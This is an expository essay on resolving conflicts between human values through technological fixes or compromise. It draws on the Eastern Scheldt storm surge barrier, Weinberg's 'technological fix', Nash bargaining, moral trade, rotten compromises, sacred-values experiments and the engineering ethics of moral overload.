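# Technological fixes and compromise as ways of resolving conflicts between human values

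## What a conflict between values is, and two ways to meet it

People often value two things they cannot both have in full, such as safety and wild nature, or cheap food and humane farming. They can compromise by settling on a balance between the two, or they can change the conditions, often with a new technology, so that they no longer have to choose. The first case is the Eastern Scheldt (Oosterschelde in Dutch), a tidal estuary in the southwest Netherlands where the Dutch did some of each.

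On the night of 31 January 1953, a north-westerly storm drove the North Sea over the region's dikes. The flood drowned 1,835 people and more than 200,000 cattle and forced some 72,000 people from their homes, according to Steenepoorte's *The storm surge barrier in the Eastern Scheldt*, a brochure from Rijkswaterstaat, the state agency that runs the country's main waterworks. A government committee proposed damming the delta's tidal inlets and raising the flood defences, which would cut the yearly risk of flooding there to 1 in 4,000. Parliament made the plan law in the Delta Act of 1958.

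Engineers left the Eastern Scheldt, the hardest inlet, until last. A dam there would have wiped out the estuary's saltwater plants and animals, and with them the sea fishing and the oyster and mussel farming. Fishers and environmental groups protested. In 1973 a special commission looked for a way to combine ecology with flood protection and proposed a storm surge barrier that would let a reduced tide through (Parma, 1978, *Political aspects of the closure of the Eastern Scheldt estuary*). A small majority in the House of Representatives voted against a permanent dam in 1974, and the final decision for a barrier followed in 1976 (Zeeuwse Ankers, *Oosterschelde barrier*). Contractors who had already started on the dam had to stop.

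Rijkswaterstaat's *Eastern Scheldt Barrier* dates the construction to 1976–1986. The barrier has 62 steel gates between 65 concrete piers, across about three kilometres of channel. The gates normally stay open, but operators lower them when they expect the water to rise more than three metres above the Dutch reference level, which happens about once a year. Parma put the extra cost of this solution at 2,000 million guilders, a figure from well before completion. Steenepoorte later put the total cost of the Eastern Scheldt works at 7,000 million guilders, out of 12,000 million for the whole Delta Project.

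The estuary stayed salty and the shellfish farms survived, but some of the ecological loss happened anyway. Less water now flows in and out, so the old tidal channels are too large for it. As the Dutch government report *Verminderd getij* ("Reduced tide") explains, the water now moves too slowly to carry sand from the channels up onto the tidal flats. Storms still wash sand off the flats, and the tide does not put it back. This *zandhonger* ("sand hunger") harms the dikes, shipping and shellfish farming as well as nature. The engineers did not foresee all of the barrier's effects on the water system, according to Deltares' *Overview storm surge barriers* (2018). Buysschaert (2025) adds that the gates will have to close more often as the sea rises, and that each closure disturbs the ecology and the local economy.

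### The terms

In 1958 the Dutch faced a *value conflict*, which is a situation in which people value two things and cannot fully have both with the options available. The *option set* is everything people can do with the technology, money and institutions they have at a given time. A gated barrier on a bed of shifting sand was not in the Dutch option set of 1958. Its builders had to develop techniques that nobody had used before, such as using a ship with vibrating steel rods to compact the seabed. Whether two values conflict therefore depends on the options people have at the time, and a conflict can end without anyone's values changing.

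While the available options stay the same, people face a *trade-off*, in which they have to give up some of one value to get more of another. A *compromise* is a settlement in which each side accepts less than it wants or thinks right in return for the other side doing the same. *Mediation* is helping the parties reach their own agreement. A *technological fix* is a technology used to remove or shrink a social or moral problem that would otherwise need persuasion, law or agreement. The most successful fixes *dissolve* the conflict by changing conditions so that the values no longer compete and nobody has to decide which matters more.

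### Options as points

The difference between a compromise and a fix is easiest to see with numbers. In the 1970s, Rijkswaterstaat and RAND, an American research organisation, made such a comparison between an open estuary, a closed one and one with a storm surge barrier. To assess security, Abrahamse, Bigelow and colleagues (1977), in *Protecting an Estuary from Floods*, tested the defences against many simulated storm levels and checked their damage estimates against the actual damage of 1953. A companion RAND volume, also titled *Protecting an estuary from floods*, modelled long-term changes in the abundance of the estuary's species.

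The partial dam is invented, and so are the scores in the table, which use a scale from 0 to 10. The last two columns give weighted totals for two imaginary citizens, one who puts 80% of the weight on safety and 20% on ecology, and another who does the reverse.

| Option | Safety | Tidal ecology | Total for the safety-minded citizen | Total for the ecology-minded citizen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open estuary, old dikes | 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
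| Partial dam | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Closed dam | 9 | 1 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| Barrier with gates | 9 | 8 | 8.8 | 8.2 |

Suppose first that the barrier does not exist. One option *dominates* another if it scores at least as high on both values and higher on at least one. None of the remaining three options dominates any other, so moving from one to another improves one value and worsens the other. Going from the open estuary to the closed dam gains seven points of safety and loses nine of ecology. The two citizens rank the three options in opposite orders, and the partial dam is the second choice of both. If they settle on it, they have compromised by choosing an existing option that gives each of them less of what they value than their first choice would.

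The barrier is a new point that dominates both the partial dam and the closed dam, and both citizens prefer it to either. Moving from the partial dam to the barrier is therefore a *Pareto improvement*, which *Guidance for Decision* (Schwarz, Bowen and colleagues, 1981) defines as a change from which someone in the community gains and nobody loses. The citizens still disagree about the weights as much as before, but they no longer need to agree on them to rule out a dam.

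It does not dominate the open estuary, though, because it scores two points lower on ecology. The ecology-minded citizen still prefers the open estuary, by 8.4 to 8.2. That small gap is a *residual conflict*, the part of a value conflict that remains once the technology meant to remove it is in use.

How much a remaining conflict matters depends on what people were asking for. The Dutch government's studies required the barrier, at minimum, to guarantee the safety of the people of Zeeland, the surrounding province, and to maintain the original environment. Schwarz and colleagues describe the general method, *satisficing*, in which a planner sets a lower bound for each goal and looks for any option that meets them all, without having to settle conflicts between the goals. If the bound is 7 for each value, the barrier in the table meets both and the dispute is resolved, although someone who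 insists on 10 for ecology still has a grievance.

The same handbook chapter suggests that an analyst use such tables to show a decision-maker the strengths, weaknesses and trade-offs of each alternative, so that someone can come up with a better one before anyone acts. Schwarz and colleagues credit this approach to several people, including Goeller, who co-wrote the RAND study. Laying out the trade-offs helps a mediator, and it also helps an engineer see where a new option would be worth having.

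### Why the barrier was partly a compromise

The two scores leave out a lot, including cost. The barrier could also have been built in several ways. RAND's ecologists modelled several sizes of opening for the tide, each of which would have had its own ecological result. Parma reports that Parliament, for financial reasons, accepted a design that cut the tide by 25%, while the action groups wanted a cut of at most 10%. The new technology had made several better options available, and the parties then argued over which to choose, weighing tidal flow against money. That argument was ordinary politics, and it ended in a compromise. *Impact of the Removal of the Storm Surge Barrier*, a study of what would happen to the estuary without the barrier, describes the structure as a compromise to avoid closing the estuary completely.

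The Dutch could already have protected people and kept the tide by leaving the inlet open and raising the dikes around it. The protest group estimated that this would cost 600 million guilders, against 2 billion for the dam once damages were included. Those figures come from a campaigner, but Steenepoorte, writing for the agency that built the barrier, agrees that higher dikes would have met the criterion. The government still rejected them. On safety and ecology alone, then, a good option may have existed before anyone designed a gate, and something else must have counted against it. It is worth checking whether people have turned down an older option, and why, before concluding that only an invention can end a conflict.

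### Three kinds of conflict

The word "conflict" covers at least three situations. The first is a conflict within one person, such as a mussel farmer who lives behind the dike and wants both the tide for the mussels and protection for the house. The farmer has no one else to bargain with or blame, and must either settle on a balance or hope for a gate that allows both.

Mediation and bargaining are most useful in conflicts between groups with different values. In the Scheldt dispute, some people cared most about drowned villages and others about a unique habitat. Each group could understand the other's concern but weighed it differently. Bargaining theorists try to work out which settlement such groups will reach.

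Groups can also conflict because they want the same scarce thing. Two farming regions that need one river may quarrel because it has too little water for both, without disagreeing about any value. Enough extra water would end their quarrel, but it would not settle a disagreement about whether anyone should dam the river. Real disputes mix these situations, so part of judging a proposed fix is working out which of them it addresses.

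### Where the term "technological fix" comes from

Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who coined the term "technological fix", had water shortages as a favourite example. He directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government centre for nuclear research. He observed that Southern California met its shortages by taking water from Northern California, and that New York City did the same with upstate New York. The social remedy was to persuade people to use less. Weinberg preferred to remove the salt from seawater with cheap nuclear power, because "water drawn from the sea deprives no one of his share".

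The phrase "technological fix" dates from 1965. Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, traces it to letters that Weinberg wrote after the riots that August in Watts, a mainly Black district of Los Angeles. Weinberg had noticed that riots tended to happen in hot weather, so he suggested to officials that the government air-condition slum dwellings. He admitted that the idea might sound cynical. In a letter that year he described the "Cheap Technological Fix" as a way around social problems, and in 1966 he made the case publicly in two speeches, the better known of which appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that December.

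In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) asked whether engineers could find fixes that would eliminate a social problem without changing anyone's attitudes, or alter the problem so that it was easier to resolve. He thought they often could, because engineering is easier than changing people. On his account, a social problem exists because many people behave in ways that society finds unacceptable. Solving it means persuading a great many of them to act differently, usually by giving up something now for a distant common benefit. Solving an engineering problem takes far fewer decisions. Once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, setting up the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, was simple by comparison.

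His leading example was the intrauterine device, a contraceptive that a doctor places in the womb. It requires one decision, whereas the pill works only if a woman remains motivated every day. In the earlier of the two speeches, *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) said that India was supplying five million devices a year and hoped to cut annual births from 20 million to 13 million. He acknowledged that the device would solve only part of the problem where a man's standing depended on how many children he had.

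The other well-known examples are seat belts and cigarette filters. The *Bulletin* article credits the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader with the observation that a safer car will reduce traffic deaths sooner than a campaign for careful driving. It does not mention seat belts, but The Conversation's *Beware the cult of tech fixing* uses them to make the same point. In a letter of July 1967, Weinberg called filters plainly easier than persuading smokers to quit, but they proved ineffective.

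The Eastern Scheldt fits Weinberg's claim only loosely. The engineering was formidable, and it began only after years of protest, a special commission and a close vote in Parliament. Weinberg granted his critics that putting a fix into effect "requires a positive social action", that fixes tend to replace one social problem with another, and that technology would never replace social engineering. He maintained a smaller claim, that technology gives the people who work on social problems "broader options" and more time.

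## How compromise settles a conflict, and when it fails

People usually have to settle a value conflict before anyone invents a better option. Some ways of settling it give both sides far more of what they want than others do, even with the same options available.

### Splitting, trading and integrating

The simplest compromise is to settle on an outcome somewhere between the ones each side favours. Klemens Kappel's *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise* (2018) uses taxation as an example. Some people think justice calls for a rate of 80% on very high incomes, others think high earners should pay a smaller share of their income than everyone else, and any rate in between could serve as a compromise. Abortion is another example. According to The Hastings Center's *Should Pro-Choice Advocates Compromise on Abortion?*, Jon Shields has proposed that supporters of abortion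 rights accept a 15-week limit, arguing that most Americans want to restrict abortion to roughly the first three months.

Splitting the difference rewards each side for exaggerating its demands. Mary Parker Follett's *Constructive Conflict* (1925) describes a wage dispute in Massachusetts in which the lowest-paid women earned $8 or $9 a week and two of their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. If the parties had met halfway, every extra dollar in the demand would have brought the women another 50 cents. The employers could not know what the women really thought they should earn, which Follett considered a great barrier to dealing with the conflict well.

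Two sides can often both gain by trading across issues that they weigh differently. In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) imagined Bill and Jack, who have no money but can swap belongings. Jack's pen is worth 10 points to Bill and only 1 to Jack, while Bill's book is worth 4 points to Jack and 2 to Bill. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill ends up 12 points better off and Jack 5, each on his own scale, although they have the same nine objects between them as before.

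Follett herself preferred what she called *integration*, a solution that satisfies both sides' desires and requires neither to sacrifice anything. In her example, another reader in a small room in the Harvard library wanted the window open and she wanted it shut, so they opened a window in the empty room next door. This gave the other reader more air and kept the north wind off Follett, which was all she had wanted. The negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes* later brought the story to a wide audience. Wolters Kluwer's *To Mary Parker Follett* urges the handbook's editors to credit her with much more than the anecdote.

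Follett told managers to begin integration by being open about their aims and looking for the real demand behind the stated one, bearing in mind that people sometimes hide their motives and sometimes do not know them. The parties then break the dispute into parts and look for an option that serves both wants. A technological fix also serves both wants, but somebody first has to invent it. In Follett's dispute over a window, the solution was to use a second window, which already existed. If the next room had been full of readers, or if she had wanted that particular window shut for its own sake, the two would have had to bargain. She granted that life contains tragedy and claimed only that people could "often" integrate.

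She also argued that compromises do not last, because people who have given up part of what they wanted will try to get the rest later. The conflict then returns in another form, which she thought was obvious in industrial and international disputes. Some compromises do last, however, and Nash's theory, in which a settlement depends on what each side could do without it, helps to explain why.

### How fallback positions decide a bargain

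Nash asked how much two people should expect to gain from a chance to cooperate. He assumed that both are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. The starting point is each side's *fallback*, which is what it gets if they fail to agree. A bargain has to give each side at least that much, but many bargains usually do, so Nash set three conditions for choosing among them:

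- The parties do not settle on a bargain if another one would be better for both.
- If they would choose a certain bargain from a large set of options, they still choose it when some of the other options disappear.
- If their situations are exactly symmetrical, they gain equally.

Nash proved that the only rule that meets all three conditions is to choose the bargain with the largest product of the two sides' gains, measured from their fallbacks. Nobody can say how one person's points compare with another's, so Nash could rescale each person's points until this bargain gave each side a gain of 1. No available bargain can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between such a bargain and the first one could give a product above the maximum of 1. Nash next added imaginary options until the whole set was symmetrical, still with no total above 2. In that larger set, equal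 gains of 1 are the only choice that meets the first and third conditions. By the second condition, the choice stays the same when the imaginary options are removed.

The rule explains why Bill gives up the ball even though it is worth 2 points to him and only 1 to Jack. If he kept it, Bill would gain 14 and Jack 4, with a product of 56. When he gives it up, their gains are 12 and 5, with a product of 60.

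Suppose now that two farming regions can build a joint reservoir worth 10 units of benefit, which they have to divide. If the talks fail, the first region can build a small dam worth 2 units, and the second gets nothing. The third column of the table shows the product of the regions' gains over these fallbacks for each division. The product is largest when the first region gets 6 units and the second gets 4. Since the regions can divide the benefit in any proportion, giving each region its fallback plus half of the 8-unit surplus created by agreement produces the same division.

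| First region | Second region | Product with fallbacks of 2 and 0 | Product with fallbacks of 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1 × 7 = 7 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 × 6 = 12 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 × 0 = 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 × 3 = 15 | Second region refuses |

Engineers then design a desalination plant that would be worth 4 units to the second region, but only if that region has no reservoir water. The surplus from agreeing falls to 4 units. Each region gets half of this on top of what it would have without a deal, so the first region ends up with 4 units and the second with 6. The regions still build the reservoir and not the plant, but the option of building the plant has moved 2 units from the first region to the second.

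A new technology can therefore change the terms of a compromise without increasing the total the two regions have to share, which is still 10 units. Both regions also have a reason to spend money on improving their fallbacks, even on plants and dams they never expect to use, and neither region gets that money back. If the plant were worth 9 units, the two fallbacks would add up to 11, more than the reservoir can provide, and no agreement would be possible.

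Real bargainers seldom meet Nash's assumptions. In *Back to Bargaining Basics*, Eric Rasmusen (2020) reached the same equal split of the surplus with a different model, in which each side chooses how tough to be, toughness risks ending the talks, and the side that is more afraid of risk gets less. Nash's 1950 theory also leaves out threats, since neither party can affect the other's welfare without consent. Nash (1953) extended it to situations where threats can matter in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*.

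### Why rivals gain from not fighting for everything

When two sides with conflicting values don't compromise, they often compete until one wins outright. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), Brian Tomasik imagined two movements racing to build the first artificial general intelligence and so control the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if most habitats disappear. Each side values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so with even odds, the expected value of fighting is 50 for each.

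The welfarists and the ecologists can both do better by agreeing. The welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering animals but keep some of every species. They would start with the animals the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the large animals do not depend on. Tomasik supposes that both sides would value this at about 60. Each would then have 60 for certain instead of an even chance of 100 or nothing.

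Both sides gain from compromise because each can grant the other's most important wishes while giving up little of what it wants itself. Tomasik illustrates this with a curve on which the ecologists' score equals 100 − w²/100, where w is the welfarists' score. Raising the welfarists' score from 0 to 20 lowers the ecologists' score by 4 points, while raising it from 80 to 100 lowers the ecologists' score by 36. The deal makes sense even if neither side cares about the other's values.

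The stronger side still gets more. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning, the fallbacks would be 80 and 20, and under Nash's rule the ecologists would get about 88 and the welfarists about 34. Tomasik accepts that such bargains weight people by their power and that this clashes with ordinary ideas of fairness, but he sees no way to avoid it.

Many people fight even when both sides could gain from compromise. Tomasik suggests that this may be because the two sides disagree about who would win. If winning is worth 100 and each movement puts its own chances at 65%, each expects 65 from the contest and will turn down a deal worth 60. A movement that expects to grow also has a reason to wait, just as a young company may refuse an early takeover offer. Both risk ending up with less than they were offered. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its stock market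 value had fallen below that.

Some aims are also better served by a gamble than by sharing. Tomasik's example is someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half the matter would give that person a quarter of the maximum value, but an even chance of getting all of it would give half the maximum value on average, so the person would rather gamble. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

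### Moral trade

People with different moral views can also exchange favours in ordinary life. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) uses the term for trades that people can make because their moral views differ. In his first example, Victoria, a vegetarian, worries about farm animals, while Paul eats meat and gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice that they would not have made for the other's cause alone, and each thinks the deal has made the world better.

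The method works even when people want opposite things. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. Their gifts would largely cancel out, so they give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which both support. The amounts don't have to match. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could each give $1,000 to Oxfam, and he could still give $9,000 to gun control. They also don't have to agree on which charity campaigns better. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective, each expects the two opposed gifts, taken together, to help their own side as much as a single $500 gift. Each should then accept the swap if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their cause.

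Some choices have no middle option, such as which of two projects two friends should work on together for one afternoon. Ord suggests they could toss a coin, or the friend whose project they choose could redirect some charitable giving to the other's cause. Either method can leave both better off than if each worked alone.

The harder problem is trust, which Ord divides into two kinds. *Factual trust* is confidence that the other person is keeping the bargain. Victoria cannot watch everything Paul eats, but she can ask him once a year, and he can ask for her donation receipts. Strangers could each leave money with a third party and lose it if they cheat. *Counterfactual trust* is confidence that the other person would not have done the same thing anyway. Paul might have been about to give up meat without the deal, in which case Victoria's donation gains her nothing, and even Paul may not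 know whether he would have. No one can check what would have happened, even with a contract, and it is harder to guess over a longer deal. Ord thinks such trades work best over about a year, between friends or people whose honesty is well known.

Moral trade can also reward bad behaviour. Someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start eating it in the hope that a vegetarian will pay them to stop. Ord replies that people would withdraw their offers if they thought the offers did more harm than good. Withdrawing them would limit the damage, but it would also end trade in the areas where people cheat most.

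There are few practical examples of moral trade. In the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, websites such as Nader Trader and VotePair matched voters in different states. A supporter of the third-party candidate Ralph Nader in a closely fought state could vote for the Democrat Al Gore, while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. Thousands of people used the sites. Several closed for fear of prosecution before a federal appeals court ruled in 2007 that such swaps were legal. Repledge, a site set up before the 2012 election, was meant to match equal donations intended for the two main parties and send the money to charity instead. The Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on whether the plan was lawful, and the site closed before making any trades. Ord concedes that moral trade will probably never match the gains from ordinary trade, largely because counterfactual trust is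 so hard to secure.

### Whether compromise is worth anything in itself

All these bargains serve aims that the parties already have. Some political theorists believe that people also owe one another compromise, even when they could get their way without it. Simon Căbulea May (2005), in *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy*, argues against this view. He imagines Jane, a politician who supports abortion rights and public funding for abortion, and whose party has enough votes to pass its whole programme. Jane compromises only if she accepts a middle policy because others disagree with her, and still thinks her own policy is morally better. If an opponent persuades her that the middle policy is better, she has corrected her view rather than compromised.

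The best-known argument for compromise in Jane's position comes from Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson's *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996). As May presents it, they hold that citizens who live under the same laws should offer each other terms that all can accept in principle. When reasonable people still disagree, each side should accommodate the other as far as its convictions allow. They think the mutual respect this involves helps a democracy flourish despite deep moral disagreement. They suggest that the state should fund abortion only with taxes that taxpayers choose to assign to it, for instance by ticking a box on the tax form. Opponents would then be less complicit in what they regard as murder.

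May answers that the tick-box makes no real difference. If supporters' taxes pay for abortion, opponents' taxes must cover whatever else that money would have paid for. He also rejects the general argument. Jane may be wrong about abortion, but anyone who proposes a middle policy may be wrong too, so doubt gives her no reason to move towards it. She can respect her opponents by answering their arguments seriously, avoiding insults and working with them on other matters. She can include them fully in the debate without writing their views into law. May accepts that she should compromise when she needs to, for example to prevent violence, and says such practical reasons are sometimes the strongest moral reasons a politician has.

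Kappel agrees with May that nobody can coherently believe that one policy is best, all things considered, and also that they should choose another. But he thinks May overlooks how disagreement itself can affect which policy is best. The policy that would be best if everyone accepted it may not be best for a society divided over it. Disagreement can make considerations such as inclusion, fairness and civic friendship relevant, and these may make a policy in the middle the best choice. Kappel restricts his argument to cases in which the parties have already looked for new options and found none.

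The dispute is about whether reasonable people's opposition to a law is a moral loss in itself, even after they have lost a fair vote and will obey the law. May shows that Jane can respect her opponents without giving way. He does not rule out that giving way would sometimes express more respect, or that the extra respect could be worth a small moral loss. If he is right, both sides lose nothing of moral value when a technological fix spares them a compromise. Gutmann and Thompson's view implies that they may lose something worth having when they no longer need to accommodate each other.

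### Bargains that nobody should make

The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit defends compromise for the sake of peace, even an unjust peace. The New York Review of Books quotes his line that the book is "in pursuit of *just a peace*, rather than of *a just ...". In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, Margalit (2009) rules out only *rotten compromises*, which are agreements to set up or maintain an inhuman regime, one that rules by cruelty and humiliation. According to Commonweal, he argues that people must avoid such agreements "come what may", and so even for the sake of peace. A review quoted by the publisher De Gruyter Brill gives provisions of the US Constitution as an example of terms that are rotten in themselves.

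Margalit's main example is the Munich Agreement of 1938, in which Britain, France and Italy accepted Hitler's demand for the Sudetenland, part of Czechoslovakia. In *Indecent Compromise* (2006), he argues that Britain compromised and was not coerced, because a threat coerces people only if they understand it as one, and the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, never claimed that anyone had coerced him. The compromise was rotten because it strengthened the Nazi regime. A single clause that does this spoils the whole agreement, like "a cockroach in the soup", as Margalit puts it (quoted in Philosophy Now's *Margalit and Limits to Political Compromise*).

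The limit is less clear in practice than it sounds. Margalit thinks a deal with Stalin was more acceptable than one with Hitler, because Nazism denied that some human beings counted morally at all. Stalin's regime was cruel too, so applying an absolute ban on bargains with cruel regimes requires judging between kinds of cruelty. May draws a similar line without making it absolute. He calls the US compromises of 1820 and 1850 morally unacceptable because they allowed slavery to spread, though he grants that abolitionists may have been unable to avoid them. He contrasts them with South Africa's agreement before the 1994 election to give cabinet seats to every party with over 10% of the vote, which broke no fundamental democratic principle.

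Bargaining theory can't be used to identify a rotten compromise, because Nash's rule includes only the gains of the people negotiating. An agreement can make every signatory better off and still be a disaster for someone else, as compromises over slavery were for enslaved Americans, who had no part in negotiating them.

### When offers of money make things worse

Despite what bargainers usually assume, a better offer can fail to bring the other side closer when that side holds a *sacred value*, one they refuse to exchange for money or other material goods. In laboratory experiments, mostly on North American students with invented scenarios, people reacted angrily to such exchanges but could often find a way to accept them. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested people with something real at stake: 601 Jewish Israeli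 settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

All the participants opposed the compromises in question, but some, the *moral absolutists*, ruled them out however great the benefit to their people. Of the settlers, 46% would never give up part of the Land of Israel. Just over half of the students (54%) treated both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return as sacred, and about 80% of the refugees treated the right of return as sacred.

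The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. A third saw a basic deal that violated a sacred value, a third saw the same deal with an added material benefit, and the rest saw the basic deal with a concession by the other side on one of its own sacred values. The table shows one set of deals for each group.

| Participants | Basic deal | Added benefit | Symbolic concession |
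|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Two states; Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Students | Two states; Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel gives up what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |
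| Refugees | Two states; Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |

When the deal included the extra benefit, participants who were not absolutists were less angry and less supportive of violence, as a bargaining theorist would expect. Absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. In some versions the benefit was a life free of war instead of money, so dislike of cash alone does not explain the result.

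The symbolic concession had the opposite effect on absolutists. It roughly halved the odds that students felt intense anger and disgust, and the odds that refugees said they would feel joy at news of a suicide attack. Intense support for violence among settlers fell to about a quarter of its previous level, although the fall in their average support was only borderline statistically significant. Ginges and colleagues report lower support for violence among the settlers and refugees, but only lower anger among the students.

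They explain both effects by a moral rule against measuring sacred things on a material scale. A larger payment makes the attempt to measure them more obvious, and so more insulting. When the other side gives up something sacred of its own, both sides bear the same kind of loss. The participants did not think the symbolic concessions made a deal more likely to succeed, which counts against the simpler explanation that they saw better practical prospects. However, the deals were hypothetical, and people who express anger in a survey may act differently when offered a real treaty.

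The same researchers have since reported the backfire effect in more groups. In a piece for the Library of Social Science (2018), Scott Atran listed Palestinians, Israelis, Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. He had given the same list by 2012, when The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* quoted him as saying that the effect also occurs for values with no religious origin, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) used brain scans to look for the moral rule. A later review, *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, reports that they found more activity for sacred statements in brain regions associated with retrieving rules, which fits the explanation but does not prove it. Ginges and Atran also worked on the brain study, so none of this is an independent replication.

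Ginges and colleagues quote interviews from June 2006 in which Palestinian and Israeli leaders made much the same demand. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, wanted Israel to apologise for the Palestinians' "tragedy in 1948" before any talks about the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said Israel could deal with Hamas once Hamas recognised Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state.

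## How a new technical option removes a trade-off

Even a good compromise can leave people with unmet obligations. Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel (2012), in *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload*, argue that people then have a duty to change the world so that they can meet all their obligations, and that inventing things is one way to do it. They write mainly about engineers, whose designs often have to serve two values at once, such as security and privacy.

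### Which part of a dilemma an invention changes

In their simplest example, new neighbours invite a parent to a house-warming party. The parent feels obliged to go but also has to look after a baby, and no babysitter is free. The case fits the philosopher Bernard Williams's definition of a moral dilemma, which also appears in TU Delft's *Dilemma of Moral Overload*, a web lecture from the university's course on responsible innovation:

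1. A person has a duty to do one thing, A.
2. The same person has a duty to do another thing, B.
3. That person cannot do both.

People who try to reason their way out of a dilemma usually work on the first two lines, asking whether the baby matters more than the party. If it does, they may conclude that they never had to go. An inventor works on the third line, "cannot do both". With a baby monitor, the parent can visit the neighbours and still hear the baby, so that line is no longer true. Both obligations remain, and nobody has to rank them. The monitor has a limited range, so the third line would still be true for a party across town.

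A dilemma can be real even when nobody could meet both duties. Van den Hoven and colleagues accept that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, but only where the impossibility is logical. People can still owe something that they lack the money, tools or political power to deliver, just as a borrower still owes a debt they cannot afford to repay. The remedy depends on what prevents them from delivering it. A parent who would be out of earshot needs a device, while one whose employer has just moved their shift to the evening of the party needs the employer to move it back.

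### From regret to a duty to invent

Suppose the parent stays at home, and is right to. They will probably still apologise to the neighbours or send a present, because they did not do something they ought to have done. Philosophers call this unmet duty, and the guilt or regret that goes with it, *moral residue*. Weighing the options can justify a choice without removing the residue, because more of one value does not always make up for less of another. No amount of money makes up for the loss of a close friend. A sceptic could reply that a parent who chose rightly has no duty left over, only an unpleasant feeling. Van den Hoven and colleagues say little in response, and their case for a duty to invent is weaker if the sceptic is right.

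The economist Timur Kuran describes the same predicament with thresholds instead of duties. A person has a minimum for each value and suffers *moral overload* when no available option meets every minimum. In the invented scores for the Eastern Scheldt, a citizen who insisted on at least 7 for both safety and ecology had no acceptable option until the barrier became possible.

Kuran lists several ways people cope with overload while their options stay the same. They make up for a lapse by doing more than they need to next time. They look for loopholes, or persuade themselves that there was no conflict, like someone who takes the train for the sake of the environment and decides that it is more comfortable than driving anyway. They avoid situations in which their values clash, or apply different values in different parts of their lives. If the clash keeps coming back, they may revise their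 values.

Van den Hoven and colleagues think that most of these methods leave the residue in place and that some are morally doubtful. Loopholes and self-persuasion can lead people to choose badly, and avoiding a hard choice can be a way of neglecting a responsibility. They quote Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that people who change a moral code to avoid dilemmas always make it less demanding. He writes that doing so for one's own peace of mind is "tantamount to an abdication of morality". Van den Hoven and colleagues add innovation to Kuran's list because it creates new options without changing the values.

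To show that people ought to innovate, Van den Hoven and colleagues use a principle from Ruth Marcus's *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980). Marcus proposed a *second-order duty* (a duty about one's other duties) to arrange things so that whenever people ought to do two things, they can do both. It covers ordinary prudence, such as not promising to be in two places at once. Nobody can comply with it completely, so it serves as an aim. Van den Hoven and colleagues apply it to societies as well as individuals.

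In symbols, with O for "it ought to be the case that" and M for "it is possible that", the duty is:

O((OA and OB) → M(A and B))

Whether A and B are possible together can depend on the technology people have. If only technology T makes them possible together, it follows that O((OA and OB) → T), which means it ought to be the case that if people have both obligations, they also have T. Van den Hoven and colleagues conclude that people in this position should look for T, and they suggest that moral residue often drives technological progress in this way.

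People can also satisfy the duty in this formula by not taking on both obligations, because an "if–then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Someone who has promised to be in two places could have avoided the conflict by taking more care, without any invention. A government can't avoid its obligations to protect people from crime and respect their privacy, so the case for inventing something is much stronger there. The formula also leaves out the resources needed to search for T. The search may use up money and talent that people need for their other obligations, and so create a new conflict. Marcus's duty gives people a reason to look for inventions, but they still have to weigh it against other reasons.

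### When an invention counts as moral progress

A city that puts ordinary security cameras everywhere gains security and loses privacy. Van den Hoven and colleagues think that "smart" camera systems, which restrict the flow of personal data, allow a city to have both. They also credit Germany's advanced environmental technology to Green politicians, whose insistence on reconciling economic growth with environmental protection led engineers to look for ways to achieve both. Another of their examples is precision weapons, which ideally destroy military targets and spare civilians, though they add that someone needs to check independently whether the weapons do this in practice.

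Van den Hoven and colleagues call an invention moral progress when it lets people meet more of their obligations. They apply the term only to inventions that do better on every relevant value, which is a demanding test. Grain farming in many Western countries fails it, for example, because farmers now grow more grain per hectare but less per unit of energy.

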